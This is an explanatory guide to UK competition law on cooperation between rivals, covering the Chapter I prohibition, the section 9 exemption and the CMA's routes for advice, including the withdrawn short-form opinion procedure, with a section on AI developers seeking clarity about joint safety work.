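# Asking the UK competition authority for advice on cooperation between rivals: short-form opinions, informal guidance and joint AI safety work

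## The law on agreements between rivals, and why firms ask first

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is the UK's main competition authority and can fine firms that break competition law. It took over that role from the Office of Fair Trading (OFT) on 1 April 2014. It occasionally gives firms non-binding advice, in advance, on how it thinks the law applies to a plan to cooperate with their rivals. It may publish a short-form opinion on a new legal question, give informal guidance on an environmental agreement under its open-door policy, or offer advice in private.

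Firms want the authority's advice because they must first judge for themselves whether a plan to work with a competitor is lawful, and they face the consequences if they are wrong. Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now have this problem because they want to cooperate on the safety of their models while competing to sell them.

### Undertakings and agreements

The central rule is in the first chapter of UK Parliament's *Competition Act 1998* (1998), so lawyers call it the Chapter I prohibition. It forbids agreements between "undertakings" that have the object or effect of preventing, restricting or distorting competition in the United Kingdom. The Act's examples include agreements that fix prices, share markets or sources of supply, or limit "production, markets, technical development or investment". Because the list includes technical development, the rule has never been only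 about prices.

The CMA's *Guidance on the application of the Chapter I prohibition* (2023) defines an undertaking as any person or body that carries on an economic activity, whatever its legal form and however it is financed. Sole traders and multinationals are both undertakings, and on that definition so is a non-profit company that sells a service. A parent company and its wholly-owned subsidiary count as a single undertaking, so the prohibition does not apply to agreements between them. The prohibition also covers decisions by trade associations, so firms cannot avoid it by acting through one.

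An agreement does not have to be a contract. The CMA only requires two or more undertakings to have expressed a common will to cooperate. The prohibition also covers a "concerted practice", in which firms reach no agreement but knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, and then behave accordingly in the market. For example, it would also cover two bakers who both raise their prices on Monday because one mentioned to the other over coffee that bread was going up that day.

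Agreements between actual or potential competitors are called horizontal agreements. A potential competitor is a firm with a real and concrete possibility of entering the market within a short time. Wanting to enter is not enough, but nobody has to prove that the firm would certainly have entered.

### Object and effect

Suppose that the only two bakeries in a small town agree to charge at least £3 for a loaf. Their agreement is a restriction of competition "by object", which means that it is by its nature so harmful to competition that the CMA does not have to show how it affected the price of bread. The CMA's other examples include market sharing, bid rigging, the exchange of competitively sensitive information (information that reduces uncertainty about what a rival will do), agreements to limit output or sales, and payments to a competitor to delay the launch of a competing product.

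Courts interpret this category strictly. They look at the agreement's terms, its objectives, and its legal and economic context, including the kind of product and how the market works in practice. The parties can point to benefits for competition at this stage if those benefits are demonstrated, specific to the agreement and large enough to matter. A respectable purpose is not enough by itself. The CMA cites a 2008 case for the principle that an agreement can restrict competition by object even when restricting competition is not its only aim. In that case, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a scheme to reduce overcapacity among Irish beef processors.

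Now suppose the two bakeries keep their prices to themselves but agree to share one bakehouse. Sharing a bakehouse is not harmful in itself, so the agreement has to be judged by its effects. If baking makes up most of the cost of a loaf, the two shops will have nearly the same costs, and each will have a good idea of how much the other sells. They may then find it easier to keep prices high without discussing them, which would make the agreement a restriction by effect.

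To establish a restriction by effect, the CMA has to compare competition under the agreement with competition without it. The agreement must have, or be likely to have, an appreciable adverse impact on at least one "parameter of competition", meaning anything on which firms compete for customers, such as price, output, quality, variety or innovation. Market power matters a great deal. With ten other bakeries in town, the shared bakehouse would probably be harmless. The CMA takes account of a European Commission notice under which an agreement between competitors does not appreciably restrict competition if their combined share is no more than 10% of any affected market. That threshold does not protect restrictions by object.

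Two further rules help firms that need each other. If the parties could not have carried out a project independently, for instance because neither had the technical ability, their cooperation will generally have no restrictive effect unless a less restrictive form of it would have worked. A restriction also falls outside the prohibition, as an "ancillary restraint", if it is objectively necessary for some wider, harmless cooperation and proportionate to it. It counts as necessary only if the wider cooperation would be impossible without it, not just harder or less profitable.

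### The exemption in section 9

An agreement that restricts competition may still be lawful. In section 9 of the Act the UK Parliament exempted agreements that meet four conditions, all of which must hold together:

1. The agreement contributes to improving production or distribution, or to promoting technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the resulting benefit.
3. The agreement imposes no restriction that is not indispensable to achieving the benefit.
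4. The agreement does not give the parties the possibility of eliminating competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

The bakeries would struggle. Sharing a bakehouse saves money, which the CMA would treat as an efficiency, but customers must get enough of the benefit to be no worse off than before. Rent is a fixed cost, and the CMA considers savings on fixed costs generally less likely to benefit consumers than savings on costs that rise with each unit sold. The bakers would also have to explain why they could not have saved the same money in a way that restricted competition less. Finally, because they are the only two bakeries in town, they would have to show that they still really compete with each other.

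In this test, "consumers" means all direct and indirect users of the products covered by the agreement, including firms that use them as an input. It does not include members of the public who don't use the products, directly or indirectly.

Section 9 puts the burden of proof on the firm that claims the exemption. The firm must prove its case on the balance of probabilities, the ordinary civil standard, but the CMA relies on a 2020 Supreme Court judgment on payment card fees to say that this requires "cogent empirical evidence" of the claimed efficiencies.

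Firms do not have to go through this exercise for some categories of agreement. The Secretary of State can, on the CMA's recommendation, make a block exemption order, which automatically exempts every agreement that meets its terms. Two such orders for horizontal agreements came into force on 1 January 2023, one for research and development and one for specialisation in production. Ministers, but not the CMA, can also exclude agreements from the prohibition altogether. They did so for groceries and some health services during the coronavirus pandemic in 2020, and for carbon dioxide in 2021.

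### The cost of a wrong judgement

The first consequence is that a prohibited agreement is void under section 2(4), so none of the parties can enforce it against the others. If a court can remove the offending terms, the rest of the contract may survive.

Section 36 also allows the CMA to fine an undertaking up to 10% of its turnover if it infringed the prohibition intentionally or negligently. People usually describe this as 10% of worldwide turnover, as *Competition Law Map/United Kingdom*, a law firm's guide, does. Section 36 does not include the word "worldwide" and leaves the Secretary of State to settle by order how to determine turnover. When setting a fine, the CMA must consider how serious the infringement was and how far a fine would deter others. Under its guidance on penalties, the CMA aims for broad consistency with its earlier fines but does not regard itself as bound by them.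 Parties to certain small agreements are immune from fines unless they fixed prices, and the CMA can withdraw that immunity for the future after an investigation.

Private claims may do firms more harm. Anyone can sue in the High Court for an injunction or damages over an alleged infringement, as the CMA (2014) notes in its guidance on short-form opinions, without waiting for the CMA to act. Under section 47B, one representative can also bring a claim on behalf of a class before the Competition Appeal Tribunal, the specialist court for these cases. An "opt-out" claim covers every class member living in the United Kingdom who does not ask to leave. The Tribunal can award a total sum without working out what each member lost, but it cannot add exemplary damages, which are meant to punish. If a product has millions of British users, even a small loss per user would produce a very large claim.

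Directors can be disqualified under the Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986, and individuals can be imprisoned under the Enterprise Act 2002. The criminal offence covers only certain kinds of cartel between competitors, such as price fixing and bid rigging. Simply-Docs' *UK Competition Law*, a page from a supplier of legal templates, gives the maximum sentence as five years but wrongly implies that any breach of competition law could lead to prison.

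### From notification to self-assessment

Firms could once settle these questions beforehand. Under sections 12 to 16 of the Act, a party to an agreement could notify it to the competition authority (by the end, the OFT) and ask for either guidance or a formal decision. It could also request an individual exemption. The authority could not fine the parties for anything they did under the agreement between notification and the end of the process.

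A favourable answer gave the parties more protection. If the authority decided that the agreement did not infringe the prohibition, it could take no further action unless circumstances changed materially or it suspected that the information behind the decision was incomplete, false or misleading. Favourable guidance gave slightly less protection, because a complaint from an outsider could also reopen the matter. In both cases the parties were immune from fines until the authority gave notice removing the immunity. It could backdate that notice only if it suspected that a party had supplied bad information.

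The notification system ended on 1 May 2004, when a European regulation changed how national authorities applied competition law and the United Kingdom changed its own Act to match. Since then, as the CMA describes it, businesses assess their agreements themselves instead of notifying them for clearance. An agreement that meets the section 9 conditions is lawful without anyone's permission, but it stops being lawful if it no longer meets them, so businesses have to keep their assessments up to date.

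For familiar kinds of deal, this works fairly well. A firm that wants to buy supplies jointly with a competitor can read decided cases, a long chapter of CMA guidance and several worked examples. A firm with a novel plan has much less to go on, and the CMA accepts that it cannot give specific guidance for every scenario. The firm's lawyers may be unsure whether a court would treat the plan as a restriction by object, because that depends so much on context. If they rely on section 9 instead, they need empirical evidence of the plan's benefits, which is hard to provide when nobody has tried it.

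Caution is then the easy choice, because a firm that drops a lawful and useful plan pays no fine and attracts no complaint. For the same reason, it is hard to know how often this happens. The OFT started short-form opinions in 2010 for agreements that raised novel or unresolved questions, and it limited their number to avoid reviving notification in practice.

### Agreements made abroad

Until the end of 2024, a company based overseas had a fairly simple test for whether the UK prohibition applied to an agreement. The prohibition covered only agreements that the parties implemented, or intended to implement, in the United Kingdom. The CMA's guidance of August 2023 still gives that rule, with a footnote about the government's plan to change it.

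The change took effect on 1 January 2025, under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Section 2(1) now sets two tests for an agreement's effect on trade. If the parties implement the agreement in the United Kingdom, or intend to, it need only be one that may affect trade there. In any other case, it must be likely to have an "immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect" on trade within the United Kingdom. Under either test, the agreement must also have the object or effect of restricting competition within the country.

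Two foreign manufacturers might agree, in their own country, to cut production at their factories there. Under the old test they could have argued that they had implemented nothing in Britain. They can still argue this, but the prohibition can now apply anyway if it was foreseeable that British buyers would face an immediate and substantial shortage. Firms that comply with British law may still break the law elsewhere, and an exemption under section 9 has no force against the equivalent prohibition in the European Union or any other jurisdiction.

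### Why AI developers have asked for clarity

The leading AI developers sell their models in many countries, and the cooperation some of them have in mind has few precedents. In a submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that had asked for comments on AI accountability, the developer Anthropic (2023) wrote that "Regulators should issue guidance on permissible AI industry safety coordination given current antitrust laws" (antitrust is the American term for competition law). Anthropic's public summary of the submission, *Charting a path to AI accountability*, repeats the request and explains that clarity would reduce legal uncertainty about how companies can work together in the public interest. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of antitrust action may deter such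 work even where the fear of breaking the law is not well founded. That seems plausible, though the argument rests on incentives and not on a count of abandoned projects. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that by September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had gone much further and was asking for an antitrust waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that, under US law, a commitment to such limits could look like an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes resistance in Washington, partly from people who suspect that a waiver would entrench the largest companies. In Britain a waiver would be a matter for ministers and Parliament,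 because it would change what the law allows, but the CMA can give firms its view on what the law already allows, which is the kind of guidance Anthropic requested in 2023.

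## Choosing a route: the kinds of advice the CMA gives

A firm with a planned agreement can read the CMA's published guidance and decide for itself. It can also ask CMA officials for their view in private, or request a written opinion that the CMA will publish. If the plan has an environmental purpose, the firm can also use the open-door policy. Since August 2025 the CMA has invited firms in any sector to report useful cooperation that they are holding back from for fear of competition law, although it promises very little in return.

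### Published guidance

Most firms start with the guidance, and many need nothing else. The CMA's *Collaborating with other businesses* (2025) is a short guide for firms new to the law. It covers seven common kinds of cooperation between competitors: research and development, production, specialisation, purchasing, commercialisation, information exchange and standard-setting. The CMA considers many such projects harmless. For harder cases, the CMA refers firms to its longer guidance on horizontal agreements. A firm whose agreement meets every condition of a block exemption doesn't need to seek further advice.

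A firm that relies on guidance alone doesn't have to tell anyone about its plan, but it has to apply general rules to its own facts. The two bakeries with the shared bakehouse, for instance, would have to decide whether the supermarket on the edge of town competes with them, and that alone might determine whether their plan is lawful. The CMA suggests that firms with specific questions see a specialist lawyer, and mentions the Competition Pro Bono scheme as a possible source of free advice.

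### Private informal advice

Private informal advice is an unpublished indication of how the CMA views a plan. It does not bind the CMA, and the CMA can refuse to give it. The August 2025 guide does not mention this kind of advice, so a firm or its lawyers have to approach officials and ask whether they will discuss the plan.

In January 2026 the CMA told both broadcasters and universities to assess their own plans before contacting it, so a firm would probably do best to bring a description of the agreement, its own legal analysis and one or two points it is unsure about. Officials can react quickly to a narrow question, such as whether a certain safeguard on shared data is enough, but they are much less likely to study a whole market for one firm.

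The CMA's *Annual Plan 2026 to 2027* (2026) restates the general principles the CMA uses to choose its work. The CMA considers whether the work fits its strategy, how much good it would do, whether someone else is better placed to do it, whether the CMA has the staff, and what could go wrong. On those principles, the CMA is more likely to take up a question that affects many customers than one about a small local deal. But it may prefer to answer a question with wide effects in public, where other firms can use the answer.

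Nobody outside the CMA can say how often it gives private advice. It publishes neither the advice nor its refusals, and firms that receive advice have little reason to announce it, since doing so would reveal their plans. The CMA's *Annual report on concurrency for 2026* (2026), which covers regulated sectors such as energy and finance, counts investigations, decisions and appeals, but not advice. It also shows that the authorities issued no exemption or clearance decisions in those sectors in the seven years to March 2026. Even someone with access to the CMA's files would find it hard to decide what to count, since a ten-minute telephone call and a considered letter could both qualify.

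### Written opinions and the open-door policy

To get a short-form opinion, the parties sign a joint statement of facts about an agreement they have not yet made. The CMA then publishes its view without checking those facts. Other firms can learn from the published opinion, but competitors and customers can also see what the parties are planning.

The OFT described an older type of written Opinion in its December 2004 guideline Competition Law Modernisation (OFT442), which explained the change from notification to self-assessment. Part of that guideline is out of date because it deals with European prohibitions that British authorities stopped applying at the end of 2020. It is unclear whether the CMA would still write an Opinion. Its 2025 guide to collaboration and its January 2026 advice to broadcasters and universities neither offer such Opinions nor withdraw them. A firm that wants one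 should ask the CMA whether it still issues them before preparing a request.

The open-door policy covers environmental sustainability agreements, such as a plan by the two bakeries to share electric delivery vans. The CMA expects firms to consult its Green Agreements Guidance first and then ask about whatever remains uncertain. Its *Working with other businesses on environmental sustainability initiatives* (2026) collects the informal guidance it has published so far. For example, 3Keel operates a scheme through which businesses jointly fund regenerative farming. In its *Informal guidance on the Landscape Enterprise Networks scheme*, the CMA told 3Keel that it did not expect to take enforcement action, subject to conditions. 3Keel asked on behalf of a scheme that many businesses could join, so future participants did not all have to join the request.

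| Route | Subjects covered | Who may ask | Is the answer published? | Stated time | What the CMA promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published guidance alone | All horizontal agreements | Nobody needs to ask | Already public | Immediate | A general account of the law |
| Private informal advice | Any planned agreement | Any firm | No | None | An indication of its view, if it agrees to give one |
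| Short-form opinion | Novel questions about an agreement not yet made | The parties, with a joint statement of facts | Yes | An indicative timetable in the 2014 guidance | A non-binding opinion, if it accepts the request |
| Written Opinion under OFT442 | Questions without a settled answer | Parties to an agreement | Unclear today | Unclear today | Nothing in its recent guidance |
| Open-door policy | Environmental sustainability agreements | Firms planning an agreement, or the operator of a scheme | Yes | None in the CMA's invitation | A non-binding written view |
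| General invitation since August 2025 | Useful cooperation that legal uncertainty is deterring | Any firm, with a preference for eight sectors | Not stated | None | To consider the submission carefully |

Firms could reasonably try more than one route. In a private conversation with the CMA, they may learn that the published guidance already answers their question, or that the CMA thinks the plan is too close to a cartel to be worth a formal request. It is much better to learn of that concern privately, before signing anything.

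### Advice to whole sectors

When many firms have the same question, the CMA can address the whole sector instead of answering each firm separately, and it has done this in several ways.

In November 2023 the CMA published a prioritisation statement on combination therapies, which treat a disease with two or more medicines together. Different companies may own the medicines, and a health service can buy the combination only if it can afford all of them. The companies may then need to discuss how to divide the price, which competitors should not normally do. The CMA said it would not prioritise investigations into specific forms of such cooperation between medicine manufacturers. This was a decision about how to use its own resources, not a ruling that the arrangements were lawful, and private claimants could still sue.

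A statement by the CMA alone may not be enough in a regulated sector, because eight sector regulators can also enforce the Chapter I prohibition. The CMA's report on concurrency gives an example from January 2026. The UK Payments Initiative was developing a central "access fee" for a new kind of recurring payment made directly from customers' bank accounts. A common fee for a whole industry can raise competition concerns. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator announced that they would not, "at this stage", prioritise an investigation into the fee. The CMA then confirmed that, on the information in their statement, it did not intend to take a different position.

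The CMA gave two reasons. It thought the two regulators were better placed to decide, because they knew the sector and had worked closely with the industry on the fee. It also wanted to give firms enough certainty, until expected changes in legislation took effect, to go ahead with an arrangement that might benefit consumers. The promise was therefore narrow and probably temporary, but it covered price, which is a sensitive subject. None of the eight regulators has general responsibility for AI models, so AI developers would usually need such a statement only from the CMA, unless their plan involved a regulated business such as telecommunications or banking.

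The CMA gave universities a different kind of help. It first wrote about their position in a blog post, *Supporting higher education providers through beneficial collaborations* (30 May 2025), and then published a full guide, *Collaborating with other higher education providers* (22 January 2026). The guide sorts the things universities might do together by how likely they are to cause competition problems, but it contains no promise about enforcement.

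The CMA thinks universities are unlikely to raise competition concerns by buying equipment together or by sharing libraries, back offices or a data centre for AI research. They can also help students to move when one of them closes a course, and they can speak to the government together. Running courses jointly needs more thought, because universities compete for students. It may still be acceptable if many universities across the country offer the subject and its students are willing to travel. It would be riskier if the two partners were the only universities within reach that taught the subject.

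When universities exchange information, the CMA asks whether it is public, how easily a reader could trace it to one university, and how old it is. It is fairly safe to share last year's average spending on laboratory supplies if an independent consultant has collected and anonymised the figures, but not one university's confidential plans for next year. The CMA also advises universities to define a project's purpose at the start, explain why they could not achieve its full benefits separately, and restrict competition no more than the project strictly requires. A firm would have to prove much the same points under section 9.

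Osborne Clarke's *Competition* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, notes that the guide largely restates existing law. That is fair, and a university with experienced lawyers will have learned little from the guide. It is more useful to an administrator who has cancelled a meeting about, for example, sharing a library because they had heard that competitors must never talk to each other. The guide does not create safe harbours for important university and research sectors, but Osborne Clarke suggests that the CMA may in time add them, on the model of its statement on medicines.

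The third kind of help was a public letter to a government minister. Ian Murray had written to the CMA on 11 December 2025 about public service broadcasters and the wider television market. Cardell (2026), the CMA's chief executive, replied on 20 January 2026, explaining how the CMA deals with mergers and with looser forms of cooperation. She wrote that of the 881 mergers the CMA considered in 2025, only 39 went to a formal first-phase investigation and four to an in-depth one. She had no similar figures for agreements between competitors, because firms no longer notify the CMA of them.

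Cardell used the phrase "pro-growth collaborations" without defining it. She came closest when she invited businesses to contact the CMA if they had assessed their own plan and believed it would have a wider benefit, "such as supporting investment, innovation and growth". She said the CMA would not be able to give individual businesses legal advice, but that it and Ofcom, the communications regulator, might "step in" if there was evidence that uncertainty about the law was deterring useful cooperation. She did not tell broadcasters whether any particular joint project would be lawful, because that would depend on each arrangement's circumstances.

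Cardell also mentioned that ministers can grant exclusions on public policy grounds. Most had been temporary responses to a crisis, so a lasting exclusion in ordinary times would be unusual.

### The general invitation and its limits

The CMA has not extended its informal guidance scheme to all subjects. Its guide of 15 August 2025 expressly offers informal guidance only for environmental agreements. On other subjects, the CMA said it "may be able to step in" if there is evidence that legal uncertainty is deterring businesses from cooperation that could benefit consumers or the wider economy. It gave an email address for such cases and promised to consider submissions carefully, but warned that it was "unlikely to be able to take action in every case". It said nothing about confidentiality, so a firm with a secret product plan should settle this before sending any details.

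On 23 November 2026, the CMA was still inviting firms, on the introductory page to *Collaborating with other businesses*, to tell it about "sectors of the economy" where it could help. The page linked to a section of the guide on how to make contact. The emphasis on sectors suggests that the CMA would rather solve a shared problem than review one firm's contract, which would suit a trade association better than a firm with an unusual plan of its own.

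This policy grew out of a wider change in what the government wanted from the CMA. Ministers issued a new strategic steer, a public statement of priorities for the CMA to take into account, on 15 May 2025 (Mondaq, *UK Competition And Markets Authority Publishes Final Revised Merger Efficiencies Guidance*). They asked the CMA to support growth and investment, particularly in the eight sectors of the government's industrial strategy, and to engage with businesses in a timely and predictable way. The CMA (2025) reproduced the main passages in its strategy for 2026 to 2029, published on 20 November 2025. None of them mentions cooperation between competitors, but the CMA itself connected such cooperation to growth by undertaking in the strategy to "step up" its work on pro-growth collaboration.

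The annual plan of 23 March 2026 made this a priority for the competition enforcement staff, alongside pursuing cartels. The CMA named the eight sectors and environmental agreements as its main interests and asked for "concrete evidence" that competition law was discouraging useful cooperation. Its *Competition law guide for public authorities* also invites officials to pass on any such concerns they hear from businesses.

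AI developers have a reasonable claim to the CMA's attention, since digital and technologies is one of the eight sectors and the government counts AI as part of it. They would find it harder to provide the evidence requested, because the CMA is asking for actual cases and Felstead's argument about incentives would not be enough. A developer could describe a project that it dropped or scaled down because of legal advice, although companies rarely like to show their lawyers' advice to a regulator. The developer would also have to explain the project's benefits to consumers or the wider economy, because the CMA's invitation does not mention safety.

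## Requesting a short-form opinion, step by step

The CMA no longer gives short-form opinions. It published its guidance on them, known as CMA27, on 4 April 2014 (CMA, 2014). It withdrew the guidance on 15 June 2021 and ended the trial under which it had offered the opinions. The document is still on the government's website and reads as if the procedure were still available, so a firm could spend weeks preparing a request that the CMA would now turn away.

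The CMA gave two reasons for stopping. It had received no applications that met its criteria, and it wanted its staff to work on other priorities after the pandemic and Britain's exit from the European Union (EU). It left open the possibility of giving non-binding views on novel questions "through opinions or other means". CMA27 is still useful to a firm hoping for such a view, because it explains what the CMA needed to know before it would comment on an untried plan. The later stages describe only what the CMA intended to do, because it never completed a request. The OFT had completed a few under an earlier version of the procedure.

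### Which agreements qualified

The OFT had accepted only agreements between competitors. The CMA consulted on adding vertical agreements, which are agreements between firms at different levels of a supply chain, such as a miller and a baker. Ten respondents supported this without reservation. Two more supported it but thought the CMA should consider making the process more attractive to businesses, and another wanted the process to become permanent. The CMA added vertical agreements, made no other changes and kept the process as a trial.

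The two bakeries' plan to share a bakehouse would have been too familiar to qualify. Suppose instead that in 2015 the bakers wanted to feed their daily sales into one computer program, which would tell each shop how much to bake so that both wasted less bread. Neither baker would see the other's figures, but the same program would guide both shops' output. Their lawyers might reasonably have been unsure how the Chapter I prohibition applied to this plan.

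Paragraph 4.4 of CMA27 required the agreement to be a future one. A footnote added that the parties must not have entered into it before asking, and had to wait to do so until they had received the opinion and used it to assess their plan. They also had to have the agreement "reasonably in contemplation", so the CMA would not have answered a lawyer's purely hypothetical question.

Meeting both requirements could be awkward. The bakers needed a plan definite enough to describe, but an agreement can exist without a contract. If they had shaken hands on the program before writing to the CMA, they might already have made the agreement they were asking about. They would have been safer recording that neither was committed to anything until the CMA replied.

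Paragraph 4.4 also required a "material link to the United Kingdom", which the CMA did not define. Two shops in a British town would clearly have had one. A foreign company would probably have needed to show that the agreement mattered to British customers or that the parties would carry out some of it in Britain.

### What counted as novel

The agreement had to raise a novel or unresolved question whose answer would benefit a wider audience. Under paragraph 4.6, the CMA would first ask whether court judgments, official decisions or published guidance already answered it. It would then ask whether anyone needed a published opinion. Someone might need one despite a precedent if it was unclear how the precedent applied to the facts. The bakers could have argued that many other small shops were considering similar software.

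Paragraph 4.7 listed three situations in which the CMA would not treat a question as novel, however uncertain the law was:

- The same or a similar issue was already pending before an EU court or the European Commission.
- The proposed agreement was itself the subject of proceedings before a court or competition authority in an EU member state, which then included Britain.
- The Commission or another national authority was already considering a request for an opinion on the same agreement.

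In each case, another body might soon have answered the question, and the CMA would have risked contradicting it. The list did not cover a British court case about a similar agreement between other parties, but the CMA could still have refused such a request on priority grounds.

Paragraph 4.1 also allowed the parties' advisers and government departments to request an opinion. A department might have asked, for example, whether food shops could safely cooperate to reduce waste. The parties had to sign a joint statement of facts, and the CMA did not explain how a department acting alone would produce one, so the department would presumably have needed willing firms.

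Officials with such a question now have a different route. The CMA's *Competition law* (2026), a guide for public authorities, directs them to the Competition Policy team in the Department for Business and Trade. They can ask the team for help or write to the CMA themselves and copy the team in.

### The first approach and the discussions that followed

The parties did not begin with a formal request. Under paragraph 5.1, they approached the CMA informally, by writing to a dedicated email address, and staff passed the enquiry to the right official. Paragraph 5.2 set out what the first message should contain:

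- the parties and the markets that the agreement would affect
- the background to the agreement and its commercial purpose
- its likely effect on competition
- an assessment of how it met each of the criteria for an opinion
- a first outline of the questions for the CMA

This was a fair amount of work for an informal approach. The bakers would have had to decide which other shops they competed with and predict how the program would affect the supply of bread. They could have contacted the CMA earlier if they did not know how much detail to provide.

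The next step was what the CMA called pre-request discussions. Under paragraph 5.4, the parties and the CMA would identify the relevant facts and the relevant legal and economic issues, and agree what data the CMA needed. The CMA would also decide whether the request deserved priority over its other work. If the plan involved a regulated sector, the CMA would tell that sector's regulator about the enquiry.

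The discussions had no time limit. Under paragraph 5.10, they would continue until the CMA had enough information and the parties had finished their joint statement of facts. The CMA promised only to bear in mind that the process was meant to be quick, and to tell the parties as soon as practicable if it was going to refuse.

### The joint statement of facts

The joint statement had no set form, but it had to describe the planned agreement, explain how the agreement met the criteria and list the questions the parties wanted guidance on. The CMA might also ask for supporting evidence if the market was complicated, and it expected to need this especially for vertical agreements.

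Under paragraph 5.9, the CMA would assume without checking that the facts in the statement were accurate, complete and not misleading. If they were not, the opinion would be less useful to the parties. For example, if the bakers wrote that neither could see the other's sales, but the program's settings page showed both, the opinion would be about a different program from theirs. *Transparency and disclosure* (2026), the CMA's current policy on handling information, also warns that giving the CMA false or misleading information can lead to prosecution or a financial penalty.

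Writing one statement together risked revealing each competitor's information to the other, because both had to describe their markets and plans in a document they would both sign. CMA27 did not cover how one party could keep its figures from the other. The bakers' outside lawyers could have collected each shop's sales separately and put only combined or approximate figures in the draft that both bakers read.

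Under paragraph 5.11, the CMA would invite the parties to make their formal request once it was satisfied that it had enough information. They made the request by submitting the signed statement. If the statement contained confidential information, they also had to provide a version without it and explain each deletion. The CMA would not accept a claim that the whole document was confidential.

### Preparing and publishing the opinion

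A senior member of staff would take charge of the request and consult colleagues, who might include members of the CMA's board. Paragraphs 6.4 and 6.5 also allowed the CMA to ask regulators, government bodies, competition authorities elsewhere in the EU and other outsiders about the market or the plan. It could share confidential information with them only if the law on disclosure allowed it.

If the CMA found a problem with the plan, it would tell the parties before finishing the opinion. Paragraph 6.7 referred to "minor amendments" that would remove the CMA's concerns. For example, the bakers might have agreed to let the program use only sales data that was at least a month old. This change could have made the plan lawful, but it might also have made the program much worse at predicting the next day's demand. If the CMA found a novel question that the parties had not asked about, it would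 try to cover that briefly too, under paragraph 6.6.

The staff member in charge would consult the CMA's Case and Policy Committee before issuing the opinion. The parties would get advance notice and an embargoed copy of the press release, and the CMA would then publish the opinion without its confidential parts. The parties had to agree in advance to the publication of both the opinion and their own statement of facts.

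This was a serious drawback for some firms. Under its current policy, the CMA normally treats a business's intended strategy and its financial data from the last two years as confidential. But a planned agreement is part of a firm's strategy, and other firms could hardly learn from an opinion that omitted it. The bakers could have kept their sales figures out of the published version, but probably not the existence of the program. Paragraph 6.10 added that, for companies listed on a stock exchange, the CMA would consider whether to treat publication as a market-sensitive announcement if it revealed the plan for the first time.

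### How long a request would have taken

The CMA expected to issue an opinion within two to three months of the formal request (paragraphs 3.1, 6.1 and 6.8), so the work before the request took additional time. It described the period as "envisaged" or "anticipated", and the parties had no remedy if the CMA took longer.

The timeline below follows the bakers' plan through the procedure. The four months of earlier discussions are an assumption, because CMA27 gave no figure and the CMA never completed a request that could provide one.

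| Date | Step | Basis for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2015 | The bakers send their first email | Start of the example |
| March to early July 2015 | They discuss the plan with the CMA, which decides to give it priority, and they draft the joint statement | Assumption of four months; no limit in CMA27 |
| 2 July 2015 | They submit the signed statement as their formal request | Follows from the assumption |
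| July to September 2015 | The CMA consults others and raises any concerns | Within the two to three months |
| 2 September to 2 October 2015 | The CMA issues the opinion | Two to three months from the formal request |
| Afterwards | The bakers complete their own assessment and decide whether to go ahead | No limit |

On these dates, the bakers wait six to seven months for an opinion and cannot start using the program in the meantime. If the discussions had taken eight months instead of four, the bakers would have waited until January or early February 2016, and the CMA would still have kept to its timetable. That delay might not matter to a bakery, but in a fast-moving market a firm's plan could be out of date before the CMA replied.

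### How a request could fail

Most failed requests would have failed before they became formal, because the CMA invited a formal request only when it was ready to proceed. If the parties left out important facts, the CMA would keep asking for them. It might not refuse the request, but the two-to-three-month period would never begin.

If the parties had already started cooperating, their agreement was no longer a future one and did not qualify. The bakers would have needed to be careful even with a trial run, since feeding real sales into the program for a week could have looked like the start of the agreement. Their request would also have failed if either of them had refused to allow publication.

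The CMA could refuse to give an opinion on a plan that met every condition if it had other priorities. It intended to take only a limited number of cases a year, and paragraph 5.4 allowed it to consider whether an opinion was a good use of its resources. CMA27 provided no appeal against a refusal. The CMA also did not commit to publishing refusals, so other firms could not learn from them which requests it would turn down.

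### The risk of an investigation

The CMA could use information from a request for an opinion against the parties who made it. In paragraph 6.11, the CMA reserved the right to use what it learned from an enquiry to write general guidance or open an investigation. It could investigate only if it had reasonable grounds to suspect something within its powers under the Competition Act or the Enterprise Act 2002. The CMA still applies a similar test when it opens a Competition Act case, which must also fit its priorities.

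An honest request about a plan that nobody had started would seldom have given the CMA such grounds. The greater danger was in what else the parties disclosed. To explain why they needed the program, the bakers might have mentioned that they already phoned each other every evening to compare sales. The CMA could then have investigated those calls, whatever it thought of the program. A firm's lawyers would therefore have wanted to check its existing contacts with the other party before sending the first email.

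Part 9 of the Enterprise Act restricts what the CMA can disclose to outsiders about a business or a living person. It gave the parties much less protection against the CMA's own use of their information. The CMA explains in its current policy that it can generally use lawfully obtained information for any of its statutory functions. Staff who learned something while preparing an opinion could pass it to colleagues who investigate cartels.

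The restriction on disclosure has many exceptions, which lawyers call gateways. The CMA can disclose information with the necessary consents, or without them to carry out its own functions. It can also pass information to certain other British authorities, to overseas authorities under some conditions, and to anyone in connection with a criminal investigation. It can give some kinds of information to people who are suing, or thinking of suing, in the civil courts.

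Before using a gateway, the CMA must consider whether disclosure could significantly harm a firm's legitimate business interests, and whether it needs to disclose the harmful part. Disclosing information in breach of Part 9 is a crime. These rules protect against careless leaks to competitors, but they don't guarantee that the CMA will keep what a firm tells it confidential.

### What has changed since CMA27

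The CMA wrote CMA27 when Britain was still in the EU, and much of it is now out of date. In paragraphs 1.6, 2.2 to 2.4, 3.2 and 4.4, the CMA assumed that it would apply both the Chapter I prohibition and Article 101, the EU equivalent. It no longer applies Article 101. The explanation in paragraph 3.5 that an opinion cannot prejudge a decision by the European Commission or the EU courts is still true but matters less in Britain.

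The grounds in paragraphs 4.6 and 4.7 are more seriously out of date. A case pending before an EU court was once a good reason for the CMA to decline to give an opinion, because the judgment would help to settle the law in Britain too. A new EU judgment would not settle the question in Britain today. If the CMA revived short-form opinions, it would presumably have to rewrite that part of the test.

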